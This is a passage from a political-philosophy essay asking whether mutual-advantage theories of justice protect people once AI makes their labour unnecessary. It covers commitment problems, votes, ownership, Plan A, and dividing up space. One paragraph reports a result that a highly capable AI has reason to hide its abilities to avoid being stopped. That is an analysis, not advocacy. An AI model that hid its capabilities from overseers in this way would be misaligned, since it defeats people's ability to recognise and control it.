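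Hobbes also considers a character he calls the Fool, who says that there is no justice and that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to one's advantage. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his word can keep his allies only if they fail to notice, and he can't count on that. This is a good reply to a Fool who needs allies, but a controller whose machines defend and feed him could accept the whole argument and still break his agreement.

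The commitment problem arises when a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. James Fearon made it one of the main explanations of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell extended the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A declining state may attack a rising rival even though both would prefer a peaceful settlement, because the rival can't credibly promise to remain moderate once it is stronger. The danger is greatest when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

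Paying the weaker party in advance could solve the problem, but the stronger party may not yet have enough to pay. In Case 5, the workers get 55 a year if they block the transition, and they know they will get only 30 if it goes ahead and the controllers break their word, a loss of 25 a year. The controllers have only 45 a year before the transition, so even a whole year's income would cover that loss for less than two years. The workers should therefore block the transition, and the two groups together would forgo 920 a year.

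James Buchanan expected constitutions to come under the same pressure. In *The Limits of Liberty*, he argues that people compare their present rights with what they could get if everyone renegotiated, so those who have grown stronger will want to reopen the terms. By this reasoning, the controllers would reopen the agreement as soon as their AI could run without workers, and the workers would get 30.

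Gauthier thinks the Fool has misunderstood rationality. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits him most at each moment. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when cheating would benefit him more. People can often tell the two apart, so constrained maximizers get offers that straightforward maximizers don't. In Case 5, an honest controller whom the workers trust gets 505. A controller who plans to cheat gets 990 if the workers believe him, and 45 if they detect his plan and block the transition. Honesty is therefore better for the controller on average if the workers would detect a planned cheat more than about 51 percent of the time.

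If the controllers had a weight of 0.9, keeping the agreement would bring them 873, and they would do better by being honest even if the workers caught only one cheat in eight. So the larger the share the workers demand, the better they need to be at recognizing insincerity.

An honest controller might still change his mind after the transition. Derek Parfit objected to Gauthier that an act isn't rational just because it follows from a disposition that was rational to adopt. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier replied that keeping an assurance is rational as long as you do better than if you had never given it. The controllers meet this test, since they get 505 with the agreement and would have had 45 without it, but only because the workers could have blocked the transition. If AI would have arrived anyway, the controllers would have had 990 without promising anything.

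Even if Gauthier is right about individual people, his argument may not apply to companies and governments, because their leaders change. A chief executive who takes over in 2045 may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. The people making the promise would have to make it in a form that their successors could not easily undo.

Mohseni proves a version of the same result for a two-period bargain between people and AI. People can stop the transition after the first period, and they do so whenever the second period's agreement would leave them with less than they already have. If a commitment device can bind the AI in advance to a later share, the two sides don't miss a deal that would have helped both. Mohseni adds that the device must keep binding the AI even though the AI may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and that the two sides must also bargain over the device's terms.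 He concludes that people should build such devices while they can still stop the transition.

The workers could lose their veto before they realize it. In another of his results, people would stop a highly capable AI if they recognized it, so such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it cares about people. The result requires that highly capable AIs are not too common and that hiding has little downside for them. A developer has the same incentive if he expects the public to stop him once it learns how little his systems depend on human work.

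### Giving people votes instead of promises

Ruling groups have sometimes solved the commitment problem by giving up power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. They argue that the poor could threaten revolution only at certain moments. An elite could promise to redistribute wealth, but everyone knew the redistribution would stop when the danger passed. Extending the vote gave the majority control over future taxes, so the redistribution could continue. Their examples include Britain's Reform Acts.

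In their model, an elite facing a constant threat of revolution doesn't need to extend the vote, because the poor can punish a broken promise at any time. Votes are useful when people expect to lose their leverage, as they may before the AI transition. Workers in Case 5 could therefore demand a permanent share of control over AI, rather than a promise of 515 a year.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that democratic institutions could still commit societies to peaceful redistribution even after advanced AI and the settlement of space. But *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labor, and it suggests that democracies other than the United States expand their role in making chips.

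The history supports the warning. An elite that wanted to revoke the vote in 1870 would still have needed soldiers to enforce the change and workers afterwards, and both came mostly from the people who would have lost the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson explain how voting rights can outlast a temporary threat of revolution, but they don't show that those rights can last once the elite no longer needs the majority as soldiers and workers.

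### Buying shares before the transition

Bostrom's more recent proposal would distribute ownership instead of votes. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and investors anywhere in the world may buy shares in them. The model is meant for the period before full superintelligence. Bostrom admits that it is very imperfect and recommends it mainly because it is feasible, since the present situation already resembles it.

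He argues that it would distribute ownership more equally than nationalization would. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that it is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for its stocks. If the US government owned the project and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because 95.8 percent of the world's people would have nothing.

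That is a fair argument against nationalization by one country, but it doesn't show that the model protects everyone alive. Under the model, people's leverage would come from money instead of labor, and the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom says that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for them, though none would be obliged to.

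His answers to the commitment problem are more useful. Investors will hold back if they expect the US government to seize a successful company, so he suggests treaties, holding companies abroad and data centers spread over several countries. He also describes a technical veto in which nine countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centers run only while at least four of them keep sending approval. At least six countries would have to withhold approval to shut the data centers down. This would give countries leverage that doesn't depend on their workers, as long as the company couldn't remove the veto or build new data centers without it.

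But Bostrom designed these measures to protect shareholders. The US government would also promise not to nationalize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. That promise would reassure investors but make it harder to help people who own no shares. Ordinary taxes would still spread some of the profits, as Bostrom points out, but mostly within countries that have companies or shareholders to tax.

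### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, is a much more detailed proposal that describes year by year how the world could delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China, which directly addresses the commitment problem between them. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centers that both could inspect. They would raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. They would also limit economic growth, because if one economy grew by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the first would be nine times as large after ten years and could crush the second.

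Plan A assumes that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander acknowledges that such agreements are fragile. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The plan therefore aims to finish the dangerous work within a decade or two.

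Keeping the two powers level does not stop both from getting further ahead of everyone else. Countries without advanced AI join as observers who, in Alexander's words, "sort-of-but-not-really" vote. In return for following the rules, they get access to the AIs, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. He adds that including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but that "it's a nice gesture for our utopian scenario." The objection from bargaining power applies even to this friendly arrangement. Most of humanity gets a share in Plan A because two governments choose to be generous, and on a mutual-advantage view those governments would wrong nobody by withholding it.

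The citizen's dividend in the plan protects individuals better. Alexander reports that it starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, an interview with two of the plan's authors, puts it at $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. According to *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments would pay for the dividend by auctioning permits for scarce automation capacity.

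Alexander also says the dividend is tied to the amount of computing power. A payment fixed in dollars would shrink toward nothing as a fraction of output, like wages in Restrepo's model, while this one would grow with computing power. It would still depend on governments continuing to auction the permits and pay out the money. The dividend begins in 2033, while people have leverage, but they would need it most after losing that leverage.

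### Dividing space by tickets or by bargaining power

Plan A's epilogue and a supplement on space governance extend the scheme to other galaxies. According to Alexander, the team moved this material out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find talk of auctioning galaxies too strange. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes the basic design as giving claims to people broadly and then letting them sell those claims. A reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* calls the claims "tickets", each worth on average about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

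According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue*, the supplement also contains an argument against the power-tracking claim. If people expect bargaining power to determine their shares of space, they will spend the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. A contractarian should take this argument seriously because it appeals to the parties' own interests. Buchanan's islanders wasted effort in the same way, on raiding and guarding. Five contenders could avoid much of this waste by agreeing on a simple rule in advance.

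But the argument supports equal shares only among people who could compete for larger ones. A state with its own AI developer might race harder to gain a larger share, so the others have a reason to offer it terms. A villager in Malawi can't race, so nobody needs to offer her anything to stop her. The best case for including her is that equal shares for everyone alive would be simple and easy to check, whereas the contenders might argue endlessly about who counts as a contender. That could be a good practical reason, but it would fail if they found an equally simple rule that left her out, such as equal shares for the countries with the most chips.

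Letting people sell their claims could also undo the equality. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* compares the design to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and a few buyers soon controlled the companies. The supplement mentions a waiting period before anyone may sell, but the essay proposes banning sales altogether, as many countries ban the sale of organs. A reader in the *AI 2040* discussion doubts that buyers could afford to buy out more than a small minority. A possible reply is that people with no other income might sell for very little.

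The supplement also considers giving out only 10 percent of the resources at first, another 10 percent after a century, and another after a millennium. This would leave time to correct mistakes, but most of the shares would remain promises that somebody would have to keep long after most people had lost their leverage.

Distance makes enforcement even harder. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, points out that if someone conquered another person's galaxy, the neighbors might not hear of it for millions of years. The supplement suggests that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that prevents the colonists from seizing resources belonging to others. In Forethought's version of this idea, the AI, or nightwatchman, would remain the strongest power in its colony, and no new probe could leave without a copy of it.

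The nightwatchman would be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense. If it worked, it would solve the commitment problem, because the parties would create it while they still had leverage and it would enforce their terms after they had lost that leverage. Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. The AI might lock in bad rules, a shared flaw could affect every colony at once, and the surveillance would be extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

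The arrangement also has to begin with the people who build the probes, who will install an AI that protects everyone's claims only if they already want to or someone can make them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for property beyond Earth. Starting early would help because the builders may still need other people's work and approval while they design the first probes.

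### Whether property would survive

Some critics think these claims would be worthless no matter who held them. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that property always depends on someone's power to defend it. The Aztecs had gold, and the Spanish took it because they were stronger. A superintelligent AI would be far stronger than any state, so it would have little reason to respect entries in a government database. Even if it formally respected them, it could persuade people to sign everything away. Several AIs might recognize one another's property, but that would give them no reason to recognize ours.

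Lermen also doubts that a benevolent AI would preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. Investors who expect their AI stock to entitle them to galaxies could therefore be disappointed even if the AI is friendly. A benevolent AI might prefer an equal division among everyone alive, but people would then receive their portions because of the AI's values, not because of a bargain.

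Alexander replied in the comments that property could survive if AIs continue to follow their companies' published instructions to obey the law and serve their users. An executive who wanted an AI loyal only to himself would have to overcome objections from the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government. Policymakers and company leaders are mostly rich, so they would want to preserve the existing order. Another commenter answered that a whole company might agree to serve its own interests at the world's expense, which seems easier than one man deceiving everybody.

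Alexander's defense is plausible for the near future. It relies on employees who could notice such a plan, refuse to help and report it, and OpenAI's safety researchers have often quit and criticized the company. But the defense weakens once AIs do the employees' work. Alexander considers whether an executive might wait until then, but dismisses this as requiring implausible assumptions about who would have permission to change the models. Everyone's property would then depend on how a few companies assign those permissions, which most property owners cannot influence.

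## What leverage people keep when their work is not needed

In Case 3, a general strike doesn't hurt the controllers, because their machines produce 990 whether or not anyone else works. But people still have votes, money and property, and they can still rebel, disobey orders or withhold their approval. These give them leverage only if using them would leave the controllers worse off, and automation may protect the controllers from that too.

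### Votes and tax revenue

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that the powerful will lose this reason once AI does the work. Their title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because the money doesn't come from those citizens' labor. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. They accept that taxes could keep people from starving, but they think a state that lives on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

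Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* that the comparison with oil is misleading. In Hazem Beblawi's theory of rentier states, a government can ignore its citizens when its money comes mainly from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. A Gulf state that owns its oil fits this description, but a state that taxes AI depends on the AI's owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production.

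The reply weakens as ownership of the AI becomes more concentrated. If three companies own it, the government needs tax payments only from those three, rather than from millions of citizens. Goldstein and Salib also probably overstate the importance of the profits being domestic. Domestic profits have always required a domestic workforce, but a fully automated data center would earn them without one. Their example of Norway, which has both oil wealth and a responsive government, is encouraging but not a clean test, because Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

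A second argument doesn't depend on who owns the AI. Selectorate theory explains what rulers do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. A dictator with $100 billion to hand out who needs 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $100 million. An elected leader who needs 50 million voters could give them only $2,000 each, and so does better to spend the money on things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. If one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that taxed it heavily or took it over, since its owners would have very few votes.

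This is a good account of what elected leaders want while elections decide who governs. But a president whose machines did the work of soldiers, police officers and tax officials would need far fewer supporters to stay in office after losing an election.

### Soldiers, officials and rebels

In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days because it depended on other people's obedience, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to carry out the assault.

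Designers could program autonomous weapons to refuse unlawful orders, and a legislature could require this, but anyone able to change the software could remove the safeguard. The power to refuse would pass from thousands of soldiers to a few engineers, and then perhaps to nobody if AI systems also maintained the software.

Rebels could still destroy things the controllers value, but in Mohseni's model the damage they can do must grow with AI's output to keep its value as leverage. *Liberalism Forever* raises the possibility that it will, because new technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to build. Rulers would then have more to fear from citizens than they do now. A contractarian like Buchanan could base a claim on this fear, although Gauthier would reject it as a gain from threats. But the leverage would belong mostly to whoever was willing to use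 such weapons, and it would give the controllers a strong reason to watch everyone else and strike first.

Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents with their own goals might conflict with rulers, and that poor AI agents might want taxes and redistribution. Such agents could restrain a ruler, but they would be bargaining for themselves and might want the same tax revenue that people were living on.

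### Spending and owning

The controllers would not gain from having other people as customers if they had to supply the money those customers spent. Suppose the government taxes the controllers 100 a year and gives the money to everyone else, who spend it all on things the controllers' machines make. The controllers get their 100 back, but they have given away goods worth 100. If the payments stopped, they could keep the goods or use the machines to make something for themselves. The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the same point about welfare payments in *AI & Jobs*, and adds that a shrinking group of owners could do the consuming.

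A boycott can hurt a single company because its customers go to a rival. AI companies that depend on subscriptions are vulnerable to this now, and will be for as long as ordinary people have money that the companies didn't have to give them. *Liberalism Forever* argues that redistribution could keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, so that it would keep producing what they want. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the redistribution would continue.

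People have leverage when they own something the controllers need. A farmer whose land is needed for a power station can hold out for a high price. The controllers could take the land, but they rely on property law to protect them from one another. A court that let them seize a farm might later let a rival seize their data centers.

That gives them a reason to respect everyone's property, but not a conclusive one, because a legal system can protect some owners while robbing others. In 1832, Georgia distributed Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. White Georgians did not lose their own farms as a result. Leicht has the same worry about universal basic compute, a proposal to give everyone a share of computing power. He asks what would stop the powerful from taking it back if its holders had no other leverage.

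Ownership also leaves out people who own nothing when the transition comes. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later revised for the *Intelligence Curse* series, argues that AI which replaces labor will entrench those who are already powerful. Someone born poor can now become rich through skill, but after the transition he would have to inherit capital or persuade someone to give it to him.

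### How long institutions last without leverage

Most people obey a government they consider legitimate without being forced to. A government that lost their approval would have to spend much more on force, which gives people some leverage. Cheap surveillance and robot police would reduce that leverage. Legitimacy might still matter to controllers who want admiration, since praise from a machine built to praise them may not satisfy them. How much they would give up for admiration depends on their characters, so this leverage is unreliable.

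Leicht distinguishes three views of what would happen to democracy, welfare and charity if people lost their leverage. On the "thin veneer" view, these institutions exist because people could strike or rebel, so they would disappear along with that power. People who kept token jobs would be no safer, since nobody would lose much if they stopped working. The "deep utopia" view, which he attributes to the AI company Mechanize, is that people share more as they become richer and would share a great deal if AI made everything cheap. Leicht prefers the "thick veneer" view. He expects habit and shared values to keep the institutions working for some time after full automation, but he expects them to decay eventually.

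He concedes that a long historical trend supports the optimists. Societies have devoted more and more of their resources to welfare and charity over the last few centuries, and kept doing so even as small, technically advanced armies made popular revolt harder. But he thinks people support welfare partly because they can imagine needing it, since most of them work and face similar risks. If a few people owned everything and the rest lived on payments, the owners might come to see the payments as a burden. By then, the recipients would have no way to regain what they had lost.

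His main evidence is that the United States cut its foreign aid, which was only about 1 percent of federal spending and by many accounts very effective. The people who depended on it couldn't vote in American elections. But the United States Agency for International Development operated from 1961 to 2025, so aid to people with very little leverage lasted more than sixty years. For about half of that time, the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for allies in poor countries, which gave those countries' governments something to bargain with. One case can't establish how fast such support decays, but this one fits the thick veneer view better than either of the other two views.

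Leicht doubts that full automation will arrive in the foreseeable future. He recommends slowing automation where institutions can't keep up, and keeping people in roles where they still contribute something. Keeping people in such roles preserves their leverage only if the roles are real. A law requiring a human signature on every large payment would give clerks some power if the controllers couldn't repeal it.

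### Vanderschraaf's game of providers and recipients

All of this assumes that people need some leverage to have a claim. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, denies that a mutual-advantage theory must assume this. He argues that critics attribute a Contribution Requirement to the theory, the rule that only people who add to the surplus may share in it. He uses a game, which also appears in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), to show that self-interested people can do without the rule.

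In the game, people meet in pairs for an indefinite number of rounds, with a new partner each time. One of them, the provider, has a good to divide. An active recipient can accept or reject the provider's offer, and if he rejects it, neither of them gets any of the good. An inactive recipient gets whatever the provider chooses to give him. The roles are random, so someone who is a provider in one round may be inactive in the next, just as a healthy person may fall ill.

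Everyone starts out innocent. Under the rule, providers offer half of the good to any innocent partner, active or inactive, and nothing to a guilty one. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. From then on, innocent providers give him nothing, and active recipients reject even his generous offers. So a provider who neglects an inactive partner keeps the whole good that day but is punished for it later. People who are inactive all their lives never make an offer, so they stay innocent and the rule still entitles them to half.

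People can benefit from this rule because getting half of something every time may be better than alternating between all and nothing. *Sharing with the vulnerable* (Eriksson 2022) reports Vanderschraaf's result that the rule benefits even an unlucky provider whose partners are always inactive, if he is inactive himself more than 29.29 percent of the time.

That figure is for a person whose payoff is the square root of the amount he receives and who is always a provider when he is active. All of the good is then worth 1 to him, and half of it is worth about 0.707, which is what he gets in every round under the rule. If nobody shared with inactive people, he would get 1 when active and 0 when inactive. He would then average 0.6 if he were inactive 40 percent of the time, which is worse than under the rule, and 0.8 if he were inactive 20 percent of the time, which is better.

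A controller who is never inactive gets 0.707 if he shares and 1 if he doesn't. He will grow old, but machines can look after him. He might fear losing his position to a rival, which would give him the same reason to insure himself as the five contenders had. That reason weakens as his position becomes more secure.

A controller who will never need support himself might still share to avoid punishment. Suppose each of ten controllers gains 50 a year by trading with the others, and supporting everyone else would take 1 of that from each. If they all refuse to trade with anyone who withholds support, each will give up 1 to keep the rest. So Vanderschraaf's mechanism requires that controllers need one another, but not strictly that they risk becoming vulnerable. If each controller's AI can supply everything he wants, he loses nothing when the trade stops, and the others could punish him only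 by force.

Even controllers who need one another have little reason to adopt such a rule. They could agree to trade without supporting anyone, and each would have 50 instead of 49. Eriksson makes this objection to the original game. Self-interested people would do better with a rule that excluded only those who will never be providers, and they can usually tell who those people are. She adds that the right system of punishment can make self-interested people do almost anything, so the theory has to explain why they would choose to punish those who refuse to support others.

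Vanderschraaf's rule would be more likely to hold if it were already in force when the transition came. No controller could then safely abandon it alone, since he would expect the others to punish him. But ten controllers could easily meet and agree to change the rule, which would be much harder for millions of people.

### When most people cannot contribute

In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) compares the game to a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a man was too sick to work, his fellow workers took up a collection for him. In Sugden's model, a worker who fails to contribute when he should loses his good standing and gets no help until he has contributed again. The model can be extended to include vulnerable people, who may fall sick but can never contribute, and who always keep their good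 standing.

Suppose ten workers are each sick for one month in ten, and the others contribute to whoever is sick. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick man. Over ten months, each worker gives 9, receives 27 and gains 18. Now suppose one of the ten can never contribute. If the others include him, each gives 9, receives 24 and gains 15. If they leave him out, each gives 8, still receives 24 and gains 16. The able workers do much better under either arrangement than with no collection, but they do slightly better without him.

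Contributors gain less from including everyone as more people become unable to contribute. If six of the ten can't, each of the other four gives 9 and receives 9, so including everyone brings them no gain. If seven can't, the remaining three lose by including everyone. Sugden therefore says that the arrangement works only if the proportion of vulnerable people is not too large. After the AI transition, almost everyone might be in the position of the man who can't contribute to anything the controllers need. The controllers would never need the collection, so they would contribute and receive nothing in return.

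Sugden thinks the relationship between those who can give aid and those who can't is plainly not mutually advantageous, since no two people would agree to an arrangement in which only one could ever help the other. He thinks people include the vulnerable for other reasons. Workers who are used to the rule that everyone who is well should contribute can easily come to accept the rule that everyone who is well should contribute if he can. It would also be inhumane to turn away someone who can't pay through no fault of his own. If this is right, aid can outlast the mutual need that gave rise to it, much as Leicht expects, but only while people keep the habits and sympathies that extended it to the vulnerable.

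In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes three complaints about the theory: that it can never protect vulnerable people, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. On the second, Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual-advantage theorists can't guarantee protection and says they must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. For people facing controllers with independent AI, the probability of protection matters most, and the conditions that make it likely in the game are mostly missing.

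Vanderschraaf says that without the Contribution Requirement, the theory might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals, and concludes that its real problem may be that it includes too much. A displaced worker would welcome this, but it would be awkward for anyone who wants to include displaced workers and exclude future beings.

### Whether the controllers care about other people

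Controllers will have parents, children and friends, and probably some feeling for their country or for humanity. They lose something when people they care about suffer, so even a theory based on self-interest has to take affection into account. But affection protects people unevenly. Eriksson points out that parents usually love a severely disabled child but may die first, and nobody else may take their place. She also objects to making someone's survival depend on being lovable, because a person in that position has to please someone who can mistreat him freely.

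Suppose there are 1,000 controllers, and each cares about a different 150 people. Together they would protect 150,000 people, or about one in 55,000 of those alive. Their concern might spread further, because a controller's sister has friends of her own and would be miserable if they starved. But a farmer in Malawi could be many steps away from any controller, and their concern for her would probably be faint.

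National loyalty would protect more people, but in a similar pattern. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) observes that states usually give far more help to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who would benefit more. It also points out that such partiality needn't favor humans. If people owe more to those who share their social lives, an AI that works as someone's adviser or assistant may have a stronger claim to his help than a stranger in a distant country. A controller could easily feel closer to his AI systems than to most of humanity.

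A contractarian who counts affection as part of the controllers' interests should also count any ill will they feel. Van Schoelandt notes that one recent version of social contract theory explicitly allows for envy and hatred. A controller who enjoyed having other people at his mercy would then lose something by making them secure, and that loss would affect which terms he was willing to accept.

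### Whether a tiny share would be enough

Even weak affection for people may be enough if helping them takes only a small share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider how to divide resources between humans and digital minds that can get far more welfare out of each unit. One policy gives everything to humans, another gives everything to the digital minds, and a third gives humans 0.01 percent and the digital minds the rest. They estimate that the third could be more than 90 percent as desirable for ordinary humans as having everything, because the total would be so large. For a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare, it is about 99.99 percent as good as giving everything to the digital minds.

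The controllers could make the same offer to everyone else. Of the 4 billion reachable galaxies, 0.01 percent is 400,000, or about one for every 20,000 people now alive. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, each person would get about 5 million. That is a ten-thousandth of an equal share, but still more than most people could easily use.

A selfish controller would still rather keep the whole endowment than 99.99 percent of it, so he needs some motive to share. But because the share he would give up is so small, a weak motive can be enough. If he saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of a revolt that would destroy a fifth of his resources, his expected loss would be 0.02 percent, and he would gain by giving up 0.01 percent to prevent it. A slight fondness for humanity could have the same effect. The small size of the share is therefore the best reason to expect people to do well without leverage.

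However, the share is tiny only if the controllers already have the galaxies or confidently expect to get them. In Case 3, doubling the workers' 30 would take about 3 percent of the controllers' output, 300 times Shulman and Bostrom's share. People would need support during the first years of the transition, when the Earth's land and energy would still be most of what anyone had and rival controllers would be competing for every advantage.

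Leicht also warns that supporting people at today's standard of living might cost more than the optimists expect. A medieval peasant's standard of living would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it because the goods and services that made it up are no longer sold. Products become better and more expensive, and some services stay costly even as manufactured goods become cheap. The end of American aid also suggests that politicians will cut a program even when it costs very little.

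The number of claimants could also grow. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could copy themselves quickly and would need a basic income at least as much as humans do, so an equal payment to everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive. A government could avoid this by limiting copying or favoring humans, but it would have to defend treating minds of equal moral status differently.

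They think keeping such a division stable is harder than describing it, because the stronger side could later take everything. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to maintain the arrangement. Like Forethought's nightwatchman, this depends on what the people who build the minds want.

### Being provided for and being entitled

Suppose everyone alive gets food, medicine and 5 million stars. On a mutual-advantage view, whether they are owed these things depends on why they get them. If the ten controllers give them out of kindness, the controllers would wrong nobody by stopping. If the controllers have agreed among themselves to provide them, one who stopped would wrong the other nine, but not the people who went hungry. Those people have a claim of their own only if they are parties to the agreement, which depends on what they can offer or withhold.

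In a note, Van Schoelandt distinguishes whether vulnerable people would receive the benefits of justice from whether anyone owes them those benefits. Like Vanderschraaf, he addresses only the first question. Someone could therefore accept everything in Vanderschraaf's game and still object that it gives the vulnerable no standing to complain, which contractualists would give them regardless of their power.

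Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories might entitle humans to a large share of resources as long as humans are much more powerful than digital minds. But they warn that basing shares on bargaining comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to a party who wants to help the vulnerable whatever their bargaining power. A generous controller of advanced AI would therefore need some other basis for deciding how much to give.

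Sugden doubts that the distinction between justice and humanity matters as much as philosophers think. He reads Hume as holding that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice, but arise from different feelings. In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that a rich man has a moral obligation to give part of his surplus to people in need. English law in Hume's day required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. A poor family whose support was required by law might not have cared whether philosophers called it justice or humanity.

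But the family did have to care who could change the law. In 1834, Parliament replaced the system with one meant to give able-bodied people relief only in workhouses, which Parliament intended to be unpleasant enough to discourage them from applying. The Reform Act of 1832 had extended the vote, but mostly to men with property. Most people who needed relief had no vote, although employers still needed many of them as workers.

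## Whether the view can include all present people and still exclude future beings

Someone who uses mutual advantage to exclude future beings can't easily defend the claims of all present people by appealing to equal moral standing. Mutual advantage excludes future beings because they have no power to offer or withhold anything, but most present people will also lack that power once AI can do their work. Giving everyone equal moral standing regardless of power would protect present people's claims, but it would also remove the reason for excluding future beings. Critics can therefore charge that the argument for present people defeats itself, because it treats powerlessness as a reason to exclude only the unborn.

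Equal standing removes one reason for excluding future beings, but it doesn't prove that they have claims. A contractarian could look for another reason to exclude them that doesn't also exclude displaced workers.

Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) distinguishes justice as mutual advantage from justice as impartiality, and each matches one side of this dilemma. In a passage that Corvino quotes, Barry calls justice as mutual advantage "rational prudence" when we need other people's cooperation, or at least their forbearance, to get what we want. A controller who needs neither has no use for this kind of justice. On the impartial account, people must reach agreement without morally irrelevant bargaining advantages, and being born earlier looks like one of them.

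The philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) drew a similar distinction in a 1990 article, excerpted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). On the view he calls justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute or do harm have rights. On a subject-centered view, people have rights because of something about themselves, such as their needs.

A proposed way out of the dilemma relies on mutual advantage only if it shows what the controllers would gain by recognizing someone's claim. Otherwise, contractarians are borrowing a reason from another theory. They can do that, but they must then explain why that reason protects living people who have never contributed anything and not future people.

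### Whether it matters that living people can make agreements

A contractarian may say that we can deal with living people, who can talk, promise and threaten, while the unborn can't act on us. Allen Buchanan cites an ancient version of this idea from Epicurus, who held that nothing is just or unjust toward creatures that can't make contracts not to harm one another. This test would include a villager in Malawi and exclude someone born in 2300.

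But the controllers gain nothing from the villager's signature unless she has some leverage. A contractarian who says that her ability to make agreements is enough by itself bases the villager's claim on a mental capacity, which is a subject-centered reason. This criterion also leaves out infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, many of whom can't make agreements and have never contributed. Silvers and Francis (2005) discuss this as the "outlier problem" in *Justice through Trust*. Digital minds, however, might be able to negotiate a contract within a second of being switched on.

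The contractarian could instead give equal shares to everyone with any leverage. A man who can throw a stone at a data center would then get half a galaxy, while a paralyzed man would get nothing. No self-interested controller would accept this rule, because a far smaller share would be enough to stop the stone-thrower from attacking. The equal shares come from a belief in equal standing, which gives no reason to leave out the paralyzed man.

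The claim that future beings can't act on us is also doubtful when the resources are in other galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a ship would need at least 2.5 million years to get there, measured on Earth. Present people who intend to use it themselves must expect to be alive then, perhaps as digital minds. They would spend almost their whole lives among beings who don't exist yet, and those beings could trade with them, rob them or refuse to work for them. If present people don't expect to live that long, they are claiming the galaxy for their heirs, who are future beings. Forethought's nightwatchmen might keep all later beings weak, but the nightwatchmen would protect only the people whose claims their makers chose to include.

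### Whether present people depend on later generations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites Barry on the point that people who never live at the same time can't cooperate or exchange anything. Gauthier answered by appealing to the chain of overlapping generations. In Arrhenius's illustration, your nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000. Knowing this, she will save her money instead of spending it on your care, unless you set aside £10,000 for him. If care would cost you more than that, you lose by not setting the money aside, even if your nephew is born after you die.

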